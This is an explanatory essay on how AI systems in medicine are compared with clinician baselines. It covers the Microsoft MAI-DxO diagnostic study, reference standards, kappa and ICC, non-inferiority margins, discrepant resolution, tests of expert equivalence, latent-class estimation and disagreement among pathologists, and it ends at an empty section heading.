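# Expert Baselines and Deployment Readiness: What "As Good as a Clinician" Does and Does Not Show

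## What an expert baseline is and how safety claims use it

An expert baseline is the measured performance of human experts on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's performance. In medicine the experts are usually doctors. A developer whose system scores as well as they do can make a parity claim, which is a claim that the system performs as well as a human expert. Developers often rely heavily on such claims to argue that a system is safe to release. Laboratories also compare models with specialists in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, where matching the specialists counts as a warning. However, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large general-purpose models and found existing methods neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons, although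 claims of "super-human" performance are common.

### One parity claim in detail

In June 2025, Microsoft reported that its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The software has a language model play a panel of five doctors who debate what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) describe its accuracy as "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". To interpret that comparison, a reader needs to know which physicians took part, which patients they saw, what resources they could use and who marked the answers.

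For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 doctors practising in the United States or Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. None were specialists, although in practice a generalist would refer many of these patients to one. The doctors were right in 19.9% of cases on average, and the best of them in 41%. The AI system was about four times as accurate as the average participant and about twice as accurate as the best.

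The 304 cases came from a series that the journal selects for difficulty and teaching value. The doctors worked on the 56 most recent. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure how often the system finds disease in people who have none.

The doctors and the system both began with two or three sentences about the patient and had to request everything else from a second language model, which held the case file. When asked for a test that the original record did not include, this model made up a plausible result. A panel of physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. The doctors had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent 11.8 minutes on each. The researchers also barred them from search engines, language models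 and other online sources, with good reason, since the published cases are online. But this means the study measured doctors working alone and from memory, which is not how they handle a baffling patient.

OpenAI's language model o3 graded the diagnoses using a rubric written by physicians. The headline versions of MAI-DxO also ran on o3, so in-house physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with the automated grades in five cases, and in four of those they thought the grades were too strict. Bias towards MAI-DxO in the grading is unlikely to explain a gap of sixty points. The choice of doctors and the ban on looking things up are more likely to explain at least part of it.

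*Science* published the study on October 22, 2026. The system identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases and 80% of a separate set from an emergency department, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians. That wording would also fit a ratio of four, but if the ratio did fall towards two, most of the change must have come from the physicians' score, because the system's score hardly moved. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with a single physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists.

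### Competitor, answer key, grader

In a study like this, experts can compete against the system, supply the answer that counts as correct, or grade what both sides produce. In the Microsoft study, the 21 generalists competed, the journal's published diagnosis served as the answer key, and physicians shaped the grading through the rubric and the spot check.

The answer key, or reference standard, is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score performance. It can be wrong, and some reference standards depend on expert opinion much more than others. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives examples across this range. Developers of a surgical risk calculator had records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, and could check each prediction of death or complications against what happened. For a system that reads photographs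 of the retina, no such record existed, so researchers used the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists. When a model writes a paragraph of advice or a clinical note, there is no single correct text, and the only check is for clinicians to compare the output with the evidence. In that case, the reference standard and the expert baseline both consist of doctors' opinions.

Some researchers keep the roles in a study separate so that people don't mark their own work. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of a system called Doctorina in Warsaw, in which eight physicians worked through the cases in one room over about six hours while an outside observer watched. Different physicians evaluated the outputs, and the competitors had to have had no part in developing the system or writing the cases. The investigators recruited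 the eight by direct outreach, and three were second-year residents, who are still in training, so the group is not necessarily typical of physicians in general.

A study that compares many clinicians and models may still have few graders per response. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) collected 5,250 responses from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, and a panel of 11 physicians produced 9,217 scores. That is fewer than two scores per response on average, so some grades are single-rater references, based on one physician's judgment. Where at least two physicians had scored the same case, the researchers could measure how closely physicians agreed with each other. That figure is needed to tell whether an automated grader that disagrees with a physician is doing worse than a second physician would.

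*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), a study of an AI system that advises patients after they leave hospital, labels physicians' replies the "gold standard" and also compares the AI's replies against them. Other physicians, who did not know the source of each reply, rated the physicians' replies below those of every version of the AI on both accuracy and completeness. Either the physicians' replies were not a standard of correctness, or the graders were rewarding something else, perhaps length or thoroughness. The AI received higher ratings, but this leaves open which side gave the better medical advice.

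### What "as good as" can mean

Microsoft makes a superiority claim, meaning that the system did better by more than chance would explain. A non-inferiority claim is more modest. The investigators set a margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall they will tolerate, and then try to show that the system is not worse by more than that. If doctors are right 80% of the time and the margin is five percentage points, the investigators must rule out a true accuracy below 75% for the system. An equivalence claim limits the difference in both directions, so they would also have to rule out a true accuracy above 85%.

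Agreement measures how often the system and the expert gave the same answer. Both may have been wrong, so one company's figure of 99.2% agreement with clinicians on treatment plans is not an accuracy rate. For questions on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether a note is complete enough, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that researchers claim only that a system's judgments fall within the range of the clinicians' own, and show where in that range they fall.

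Failing to find a difference does not show that a model is non-inferior or equivalent to clinicians, because a small enough test will miss even a large gap. *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares a model that sorts retinal images into normal and abnormal with seven expert graders. The most junior graders fell outside the confidence band around the model's results, and the more senior ones fell inside it, with one exception. The paper concludes that the model performed at the level of the most experienced graders. That is reasonable as a description, but with fewer images the band would have been wider, and more of the graders would have counted as the model's equals.

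### Four measures

Two measures of accuracy matter for a yes-or-no judgment. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the problem that a system flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the problem that it clears. Most systems can trade one for the other by changing how readily they flag a case. The retinal comparison plotted this trade-off as a curve, with each human grader as a single point.

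Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what would be expected by chance. It equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed examples that show how much these measures can differ. In them, an AI grader and a group of clinicians each label 100 AI-written notes as safe or unsafe, based on whether the note kept an instruction to seek emergency care. The clinicians' labels serve as the reference. The table gives their cases, with specificity and kappa calculated from the counts.

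| Notes and errors | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe; 5 missed, 5 false alarms | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 5 unsafe; 5 missed, 5 false alarms | 90% | 0% | 95% | −0.05 |
| 5 unsafe; 5 missed, no false alarms | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 5 unsafe; none missed, 5 false alarms | 95% | 100% | 95% | 0.64 |

When half the notes are unsafe, chance would give 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. When only five are unsafe, two raters who call nearly everything safe will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. Kappa therefore shows that the graders in the middle rows are useless, which raw agreement does not. But kappa does not measure safety. The grader in the top row has the highest kappa and let five unsafe notes through, while the grader in the bottom row let none through.

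The problem has also occurred in a real evaluation. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a paediatric decision-support system in which AI graders agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the researchers asked for a pass or fail instead, the same graders passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Scores on a numerical scale need a different statistic, the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the cases rather than from the raters or chance. Suppose one doctor scores the severity of three patients as 2, 5 and 8, and a harsher colleague gives 4, 7 and 10. The variance between patients is 9, the variance between the two doctors' averages is 2, and there is no remaining variance, so the ICC is 9 / (9 + 2), or about 0.82. If the patients were more alike, one doctor might give 4, 5 and 6 and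 the other 6, 7 and 8. The doctors would still differ by exactly two points on each patient, but the variance between patients would drop to 1 and the ICC to 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.33. A high ICC may therefore reflect a varied set of patients as much as agreement between doctors. Another version of the ICC ignores constant differences between raters and would be 1.0 in both cases, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

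### From a test result to a release

Deployment readiness means sufficient evidence that a system will be acceptably safe and useful in a stated setting, with stated users and safeguards. A model can therefore be ready only for a particular use, under particular safeguards. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, start their evaluations from a particular user with a particular goal. In their view, the main risk for a member of the public who types in symptoms is a missed warning sign that should have sent the person to urgent care, while for a clinician who wants a draft discharge summary it is a factual error or omission in the record. They propose that clinical and development teams set pass marks for each application according to its risk. Abou Mrad and colleagues likewise want more evidence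 when the possible harm is greater, the system reaches more patients or the decision is harder to reverse.

All the results so far concern standalone performance, meaning what a system achieves when no human alters its output. A developer who argues that a system is safe to release because it matches experts on a test needs several further premises, any of which could be false even if the test result is correct.

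The expert judgments used as a reference have to be sound. In a study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three academic urologists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations were meaningful. They applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct.

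The experts also have to represent the people whose work the system would do or support, and be tested under roughly normal working conditions. MAI-DxO outperformed generalists who worked without reference works. That result is a poor guide to how it would compare with a hospital team, but it may be a better guide to how it would compare with a single generalist in a remote clinic who has nobody to ask.

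The system's errors must also be comparable to the doctors' in kind as well as in number. Two readers may each miss five patients in a hundred, but if one misses slow conditions that the next appointment will catch and the other misses heart attacks, the second is more dangerous. It also matters whether the system makes mistakes on the same patients as the doctors do, because if it does, it makes a weak second opinion.

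Safety claims based on an expert baseline also depend on the people around the system behaving as they did before it arrived. Doctors who see a machine's suggestion may check less, or defer to it over their own reading. Abou Mrad and colleagues point to a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Measuring the radiologists and the system separately would not have revealed this effect.

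The remaining question is whether patient outcomes in actual use are at least as good as they were before. The Microsoft simulation did not establish this, as EconoTimes noted, and a hospital study is planned. Even one good trial would not settle the question permanently. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want developers and health systems to keep monitoring a model after release, because people change what they ask and expect of it as they get used to it.

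## What a comparison with fallible experts can prove

Suppose researchers score an AI system against one doctor's judgment on yes-or-no cases, and the doctor is right 90% of the time. The system's score is the share of cases on which the two agree. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right and *e* the share the doctor gets right. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely, then:

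agreement = *ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)

The term *ae* is the share of cases that both get right. The rest is the share that both get wrong, which counts as agreement because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. A system that is right 95% of the time will agree with this doctor on 86% of cases (0.855 + 0.005). The researchers would report 86% accuracy for a system that is more accurate than the doctor.

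| System | True accuracy | Agreement with the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Errors independent of the doctor's | 95% | 86% |
| Errors independent of the doctor's | 90% | 82% |
| Repeats all of the doctor's errors | 90% | 100% |

When systems are scored by how often they agree with the doctor, an exact copy of the doctor scores 100%, while a perfect system scores 90% because the doctor is wrong in 10% of cases. A system that copies only some of the doctor's errors can also outscore a more accurate one. For example, a system that makes eight errors in a hundred cases, seven of them on cases that the doctor also gets wrong, agrees with the doctor on 96% of cases. That is ten points more than the system that is right 95% of the time.

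Researchers seldom know how much the errors overlap, so one response is to report the full range of possible scores. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) does this for diagnostic models scored against labels from a language model. It computes a best case, in which the two sets of predictions overlap as much as possible, and a worst case, in which they overlap as little as possible. If a system and a doctor are each right 90% of the time, they could agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of cases.

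Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. Hui and Walter noted in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) that computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct, and cited a 1971 study of asthma and bronchitis. In 1988, Walter and Irwig warned against assuming that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always accurate, at least compared with a junior student's.

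### Correcting for the expert's errors

Experts may be better at recognising right answers than at catching wrong ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) allows for this by giving the human reviewer two rates: *s*, the share of right answers the reviewer marks as right, and *α*, the share of wrong answers the reviewer marks as right. A system with true accuracy *θ* then gets a measured score of *r* = *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*).

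Suppose the reviewer approves 95% of right answers (*s*) and 20% of wrong ones (*α*). A system that is right 90% of the time then scores 87.5%, and a system that is right half the time scores 57.5%. The reviewer's errors lower the stronger system's score and raise the weaker one's, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 30. Anyone who knows the two approval rates can recover a system's true accuracy (*θ*) from its score (*r*), using *θ* = (*r* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*). For the stronger system, that is (0.875 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 90%. But to estimate the two rates, researchers need some cases whose true answers they know from another source. If the reviewer approves right and wrong answers equally often, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

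Label errors matter more the closer a system is to the experts. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller speaking Tamil has finished a turn, includes an estimate of the highest score its labels can support. Labels on which two sources of evidence agreed made up 62.3% of the test set and were 99.3% accurate. The disputed labels were 93.5% accurate, which gives a weighted average of 97.1%. A model that scored much above that would be reproducing labelling errors. The best model scored 86.13%, so flawed labels are not what limits it at present. They would become a serious obstacle for a model scoring 96%, around where developers like to claim parity with experts. The 97.1% estimate is uncertain because it comes from 197 clips that one person listened to, and three of that person's verdicts turned out to be wrong.

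Under some conditions, researchers can show that a model is more accurate than its human annotators without knowing the true answers. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) first set an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy. If one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right, the average annotator's accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement between annotators. For example, if pairs of annotators in a large pool agree on 81% of cases on average, the average annotator is right on at most 90%. Xu and colleagues then set a lower limit on the model's accuracy, which is its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label. A model that agreed with that label on 93% of cases would therefore be more accurate than the average annotator.

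The floor assumes that, on cases the combined label gets wrong, the model gives the true answer more often than any particular wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, this means the model must be right on more than half of those cases. A model trained to imitate human labels might well fall short of this, and one that copies the humans' errors certainly would. The method also needs a lot of data. With a ceiling of 90% and a floor of 93%, the formulas in Xu and colleagues require about 5,000 cases for 95% confidence that the model is better. They applied the method to sentiment classification and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and concluded that several models were probably already better than the average annotator, if the assumptions hold.

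### Second looks at disputed cases

Researchers who doubt a reference often send the disputed cases to another expert, but this can make the result less accurate.

If the system and the doctor each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 60 of those errors are shared, they agree on 920 cases and differ on 80. An adjudicator who is never wrong reviews the 80 and sides with each 40 times, so the system's score rises from 92% to 96%, although its true accuracy is 90%. The 60 shared errors still count as correct because they are among the agreements, which nobody reviewed. A random sample of 100 agreements would probably include six or seven of them. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that auditors who do not know the automated verdict review such a sample whenever disagreement triggers adjudication.

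In diagnostic testing, this practice is called discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has a section on statistically inappropriate practices and an appendix on the problems with discrepant resolution. According to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, an earlier draft of the guidance said that discrepant resolution alone was an inadequate way to judge a new test against an imperfect standard.

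The bias is worse when researchers re-review only the cases that went against the system. Suppose one physician approves 91% of an AI system's treatment plans, a second physician reviews the rejected 9%, and the study counts a plan as acceptable if either physician approves it. The second review can raise the approval rate but not lower it. If the second physician also approves 91% of plans, independently of the first, the final approval rate is 1 − 0.09², or 99.2%. If the study had required both approvals, the rate would have been 0.91², or 82.8%, with the same physicians reviewing the same plans. Real reviewers tend to object to the same plans, which would bring the two rates closer together, but a reader who sees only "99.2% approved" cannot tell how much the rule raised the rate. The rule also lets more unsafe plans through. If each physician independently approves 30% of unsafe plans,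 51% of them will be counted as acceptable.

Review results also depend on what the reviewer is looking for, at least when the reviewer is a model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which changing only the instruction given to an AI judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

### Margins and small samples

Even with a perfect reference, chance limits what a comparison can prove. Suppose doctors are right on 90 of 100 cases and a model is right on 82 of another 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the model being about two points better to about 18 points worse. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but this doesn't show that the model performed as well as the doctors, as a careless report might claim. With 1,000 cases on each side and the same percentages,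 the interval would run from five to 11 points worse.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the system, so a small study will usually fail instead of passing by default. A system can also be significantly worse than experts and still be non-inferior. If doctors are right on 90% of 10,000 cases and a model is right on 88.5% of another 10,000, the model is almost certainly worse, but by no more than about 2.4 points, well inside a five-point margin.

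Stricter margins require more cases. If a system and its human comparators are both truly right 90% of the time, a study with a five-point margin needs about 565 cases on each side for an 80% chance of success, while a study with a two-point margin needs about 3,500. Investigators therefore have a reason to prefer loose margins, so the margin needs a clinical justification.

Margins can also accumulate across releases. Abou Mrad and colleagues want developers to compare each changed system with the version it would replace, on cases not used in development. That is sensible for a single change, but if each version may be two points worse than the last, five releases could lose ten points without failing a test. Comparing each version with a fixed standard, such as current clinical care, would reveal this decline.

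A margin on average accuracy offers little protection against rare, severe errors. Suppose emergencies make up 3% of cases. A system that misses every emergency but handles everything else as well as the doctors do loses at most three points of accuracy, so it would be found non-inferior in a large enough study with a five-point margin. Or suppose a doctor and a model each make 20 errors in 1,000 cases, so both are 98% accurate. The doctor misses one emergency and makes 19 harmless slips, while the model misses five and makes 15. If a missed emergency counts as 50 times worse than a slip, the doctor's errors add up to 69 and the model's to 265. The weight of 50 is arbitrary, but weighting all errors equally, as average accuracy does, is also a choice.

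Accuracy measures can conceal the burden of false alarms in the same way. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) studied how to evaluate software that detects seizures in newborn babies from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They simulated a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and made seizures progressively rarer. The area under the curve, which summarizes the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, stayed at 0.9 throughout. When seizure and non-seizure samples were equally common, false detections were far fewer than true ones. At 50 non-seizure samples for each seizure sample, nurses would have to deal with more than five false detections for every true one.

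Investigators often report that none of the worst harms occurred, but this may prove little about how rare those harms are. By the rule of three, the highest rate of harm still compatible with seeing none in *n* independent cases is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This is because the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true rate is *p*, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A study that finds no harm in 250 cases is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 1.2%, or 12,000 patients in a million. If the true rate were one in 1,000, investigators would find no harm in 78% of studies of that size. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases without harm.

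The rule holds only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use and reviewers recognise harmful outputs. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful outputs, the limit doubles, and 250 cases with no reported harm are compatible with a harm rate as high as 2.4%.

### Tests of expert equivalence

When a task has no answer key, some researchers test whether the system could pass as one of the experts, instead of trying to measure its accuracy. Kljajic and colleagues compared three kinds of test that developers have used to claim expert-level performance.

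One is the statistical Turing test, which replaces each expert in turn with the AI. In the version that Kljajic and colleagues recommend, it works as follows:

1. Several experts label the same recordings. The researchers measure the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters.
2. They recompute kappa on many random resamples of the data, a procedure called bootstrapping, to see how much it varies by chance. The distance from the average down to the 2.5th percentile becomes the margin.
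3. They replace one expert's labels with the AI's and compute the change in kappa, then restore that expert and do the same for each of the others.
4. They average these changes within each resample. The AI passes if the 5th percentile of the averages is a smaller loss than the margin.

An earlier version of the test let the AI pass if the 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement included zero for at least one replaced expert. This repeats the mistake of treating "no significant difference" as equivalence, since a smaller dataset widens the interval and makes passing easier. The revised test is better, but its margin is still based on sampling variation among the experts, not on a judgment about how much lost agreement would harm babies.

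A second kind of test compares how often the experts agree with each other with how often the AI agrees with their majority verdict. The AI passes if the two confidence intervals overlap or if its own is higher. This favours the AI, because a majority verdict is usually more reliable than a single expert. If three experts are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors and two equally common answers, any two of them agree on 68% of cases, but their majority verdict is right on 89.6%. An AI that is right only 75% of the time would agree with that verdict on about 70% of cases, a higher agreement rate than the experts', even though it is less accurate than each of them.

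In the pairwise test, each expert serves in turn as the reference for the others and for the AI. The differences between the experts' scores define a margin, and the AI passes if its worst result is no lower than the experts' worst. One expert whose judgments differ sharply from the others' can therefore make the test much easier to pass.

Kljajic and colleagues generated 116 artificial datasets, each with 30 simulated raters, to find out which tests could separate good raters from bad ones. Between one and 29 of the raters were "experts", who followed the known truth closely. The rest labelled too many seizures, labelled too few or made errors in no consistent direction. Each rater took the AI's place and was compared with the other 29. A good test would pass the experts and fail everyone else. The score in the table is the share of correct decisions, weighted towards datasets with more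 experts. The ranges cover four conditions, which differed in how rare seizures were and how the non-experts erred.

| Test | Condition for passing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, average | Average loss of kappa is within the margin | 0.964–0.993 |
| Replacement, majority | Loss is within the margin for most experts replaced | 0.849–0.926 |
| AI against consensus, with kappa | Intervals overlap, or the AI's is higher | 0.842–0.884 |
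| Replacement, all | Loss is within the margin for every expert replaced | 0.731–0.817 |
| Pairwise | AI's worst result is no lower than the experts' worst | 0.658–0.690 |
| Replacement, any | Loss is within the margin for at least one expert replaced | 0.658–0.662 |

A test that passed everyone would score 0.656. The pairwise tests and the replacement test that required a match with at least one expert did hardly better, because they passed nearly all the non-experts. The test that required a match with every expert rejected all the non-experts, but also many experts. Replacing kappa with another agreement statistic, AC1, lowered the averaging test's score to between 0.80 and 0.85 in the datasets where seizures were rare. When non-seizure samples outnumber seizure samples by more than about ten to one, AC1 can stay above 0.9 even for a rater who finds no seizures.

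Kljajic and colleagues then tried a real detector from 2019 that an earlier study had reported to be non-inferior by a different criterion. It had an area under the curve of 0.908 but missed about 27% of seizure samples. It failed all four replacement tests that used kappa but passed the comparison with the consensus. On the averaging test, the lower limit was a loss of 0.176 in kappa, and the test allowed a loss of only 0.077. Whether this detector is "expert level" therefore depends on the test, and a developer free to choose the test afterwards could choose one that it passes.

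The evidence for the averaging test is not conclusive. Two of the four authors work for a company, CergenX, and one of them was lead author of the study that introduced the test's original form. The simulated non-experts were also deliberately crude, so the high scores may not carry over to a rater who is competent but has one dangerous blind spot. The lenient tests' failures are still informative, because a test that cannot reject crude raters is unlikely to reject subtly flawed ones.

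### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test for researchers who want to replace human annotators with a language model, for example to grade other models' answers. The test requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. The researchers hold out one annotator and check, item by item, whether the model or the held-out person better matches the remaining annotators, counting ties as successes for both. They then test whether the model's success rate exceeds the person's minus an allowance, *ε*. They repeat this for every annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it "wins" against at least half of them.

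With the allowance, a model can win while being worse than the expert. Suppose the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the held-out expert does on 75% of items, and the expert matches them at least as well as the model does on 90%. The expert is ahead by 15 points, but Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, so with enough items the model wins. They recommend 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is larger for experts because a model saves more when it replaces someone expensive, and because experts are more reliable. This may be reasonable for labelling a research dataset, but in a safety argument it would mean accepting a larger shortfall because doctors are expensive. The size of the allowance, *ε*, can also decide the result. The four models in their analysis passed on almost every dataset with *ε* above 0.3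 and failed on almost every one with *ε* below 0.05.

A model can pass on the whole task while failing on parts of it. On a set of skin-lesion images, every model that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on colour-related features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When only one expert is available, they say, researchers can treat that expert's answers as correct, recruit some non-experts and test whether the model matches the expert better than the non-experts do. They concede that recruiting weak non-experts makes the model look good, and that the procedure cannot fully prevent this.

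Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the method to datasets in which different people label different items. For each item they draw three human labels, replace one with the model's and compare agreement before and after. By default the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%, so the less the humans agree, the more the model may reduce agreement and still pass. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model may reduce agreement by 0.04 if human agreement is 0.60, and by 0.08 if it is 0.20. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

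They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on eight of 17. One image dataset also had true labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works on an easy task where people are 94% accurate, but weaker evidence that it works on tasks where experts are often wrong.

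All these tests share the original formula's weakness, because they reward agreeing with the experts. Calderon and colleagues prove that on tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the annotators' majority answer gets the best possible score under their test. When the majority is wrong, a model that gave the true answer would score lower. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the model limits any test built on human labels. When they simulated such a bias, their test still accepted worse models less than 5% of the time, but this result depends on the kind of bias they simulated.

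### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Latent-class methods estimate the error rates of both the expert and the system without assuming that either is correct. They model each patient's real condition as a hidden variable and find the error rates that best explain the results.

Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. The six unknowns are the false positive and false negative rates of each test and the prevalence in each population. Within a population, every patient falls into one of four groups (both tests positive, both negative, only the first positive, or only the second positive). The shares of the four groups must add up to one, so each population provides three independent numbers, and two populations provide the six needed to solve for the unknowns. The equations have two mirror-image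 solutions, and researchers choose between them by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. In the school district, 18 people had positive Mantoux results, and 14 of them also had positive Tine results. If the Mantoux test were always right, the Tine test's sensitivity would be 78%. Hui and Walter's model, which doesn't assume this, gives about 97%. The estimated share of the school group with the disease was under 3%, so even a Mantoux false positive rate below 1% would produce three or four of the 18 positives. The Tine test was therefore probably right about most of the people it seemed to miss. Hui and Walter checked their estimates against a separate group of 362 patients with tuberculosis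 confirmed by laboratory culture. In that group, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine test missed 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%.

The method needs three assumptions, which the veterinary study *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists. Prevalence must differ between the populations. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations, which might not be true if one hospital sees more advanced disease. The tests must also be conditionally independent, meaning that once a patient's true condition is known, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of the other.

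Conditional independence is the hardest assumption to defend when the two "tests" are a doctor and a model. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A doctor and a model reading the same scan may both miss a faint tumour, especially if the model learned from doctors' labels. If the model simply copied the doctor, the two would never disagree, and the best-fitting solution would be that neither ever makes a mistake.

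In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) measured the bias in less extreme cases. They simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and analysed 504,000 datasets as if all four were independent. The analysis typically overestimated the sensitivity of the linked tests by nine percentage points, and in some settings by almost 40. It also underestimated the specificity of the two unlinked tests. If a doctor and a model were the linked pair, both would look better than they are, and a laboratory test with independent errors would look worse.

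Analysts often check the fit of such a model to find out which tests are linked. In these simulations, the most common graphical check detected a problem in 74.3% of the datasets, but it identified the right pair only 12.1% of the time and wrongly pointed to the two unlinked tests 64.9% of the time. An analyst who relied on it to locate the problem would usually have corrected the wrong pair. It is safer to use knowledge of how the tests work to decide which of them might fail together, and to include at least one measure, such as a biopsy or the patient's later course, that does not depend on anyone's reading of the same scan.

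## How far experts agree with one another

Experts often differ even when they judge the same material under the same instructions. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared pathologists' readings with diagnoses agreed on by a panel of three experts. Each of 115 pathologists read 60 biopsies, one slide per biopsy. They matched the panel in 5,194 of 6,900 readings, or 75.3%. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer. The pathologist Andrew Beck pointed out in *Progress in Medicine* (2015) that it was only 48% for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not yet cancer. The pathologists under-diagnosed atypia in 35% of cases (Jensen, 2015).

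Many pathologists were frustrated that the study seemed to suggest that nearly a quarter of diagnoses might be wrong, according to CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*. They had reason to object, because the overall rate depends on the mix of cases. With nine invasive cancers for every case of atypia, the same pathologists would have matched the panel about 91% of the time, and with equal numbers of each, 72%. The panel's answers were also open to question. Its members had agreed unanimously on only 75% of cases when they read alone, HealthDay (2015) reported, so the remaining answers came out of discussion. (Three people agreeing is a stricter test than one person matching a panel, so the two 75% figures don't show that the panel was no more consistent than the participants.)

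Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that pathologists who re-read their own cases months later gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases. Much of the disagreement about atypia therefore can't come from lasting differences between pathologists.

Eye specialists show a similar pattern. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, most of them at Google, had three retina specialists grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can destroy sight. The specialists first graded 1,813 usable images alone on a five-step scale, then discussed every image on which they had differed until they agreed. Measured against that consensus, each specialist had caught only 74% to 82% of cases of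 moderate or worse disease, although their specificity was about 99%. A majority vote of their original grades would have caught 88.1%, missing 25 of the 210 cases. For 22 of those 25, the majority grade was "no retinopathy".

### Two studies of written advice

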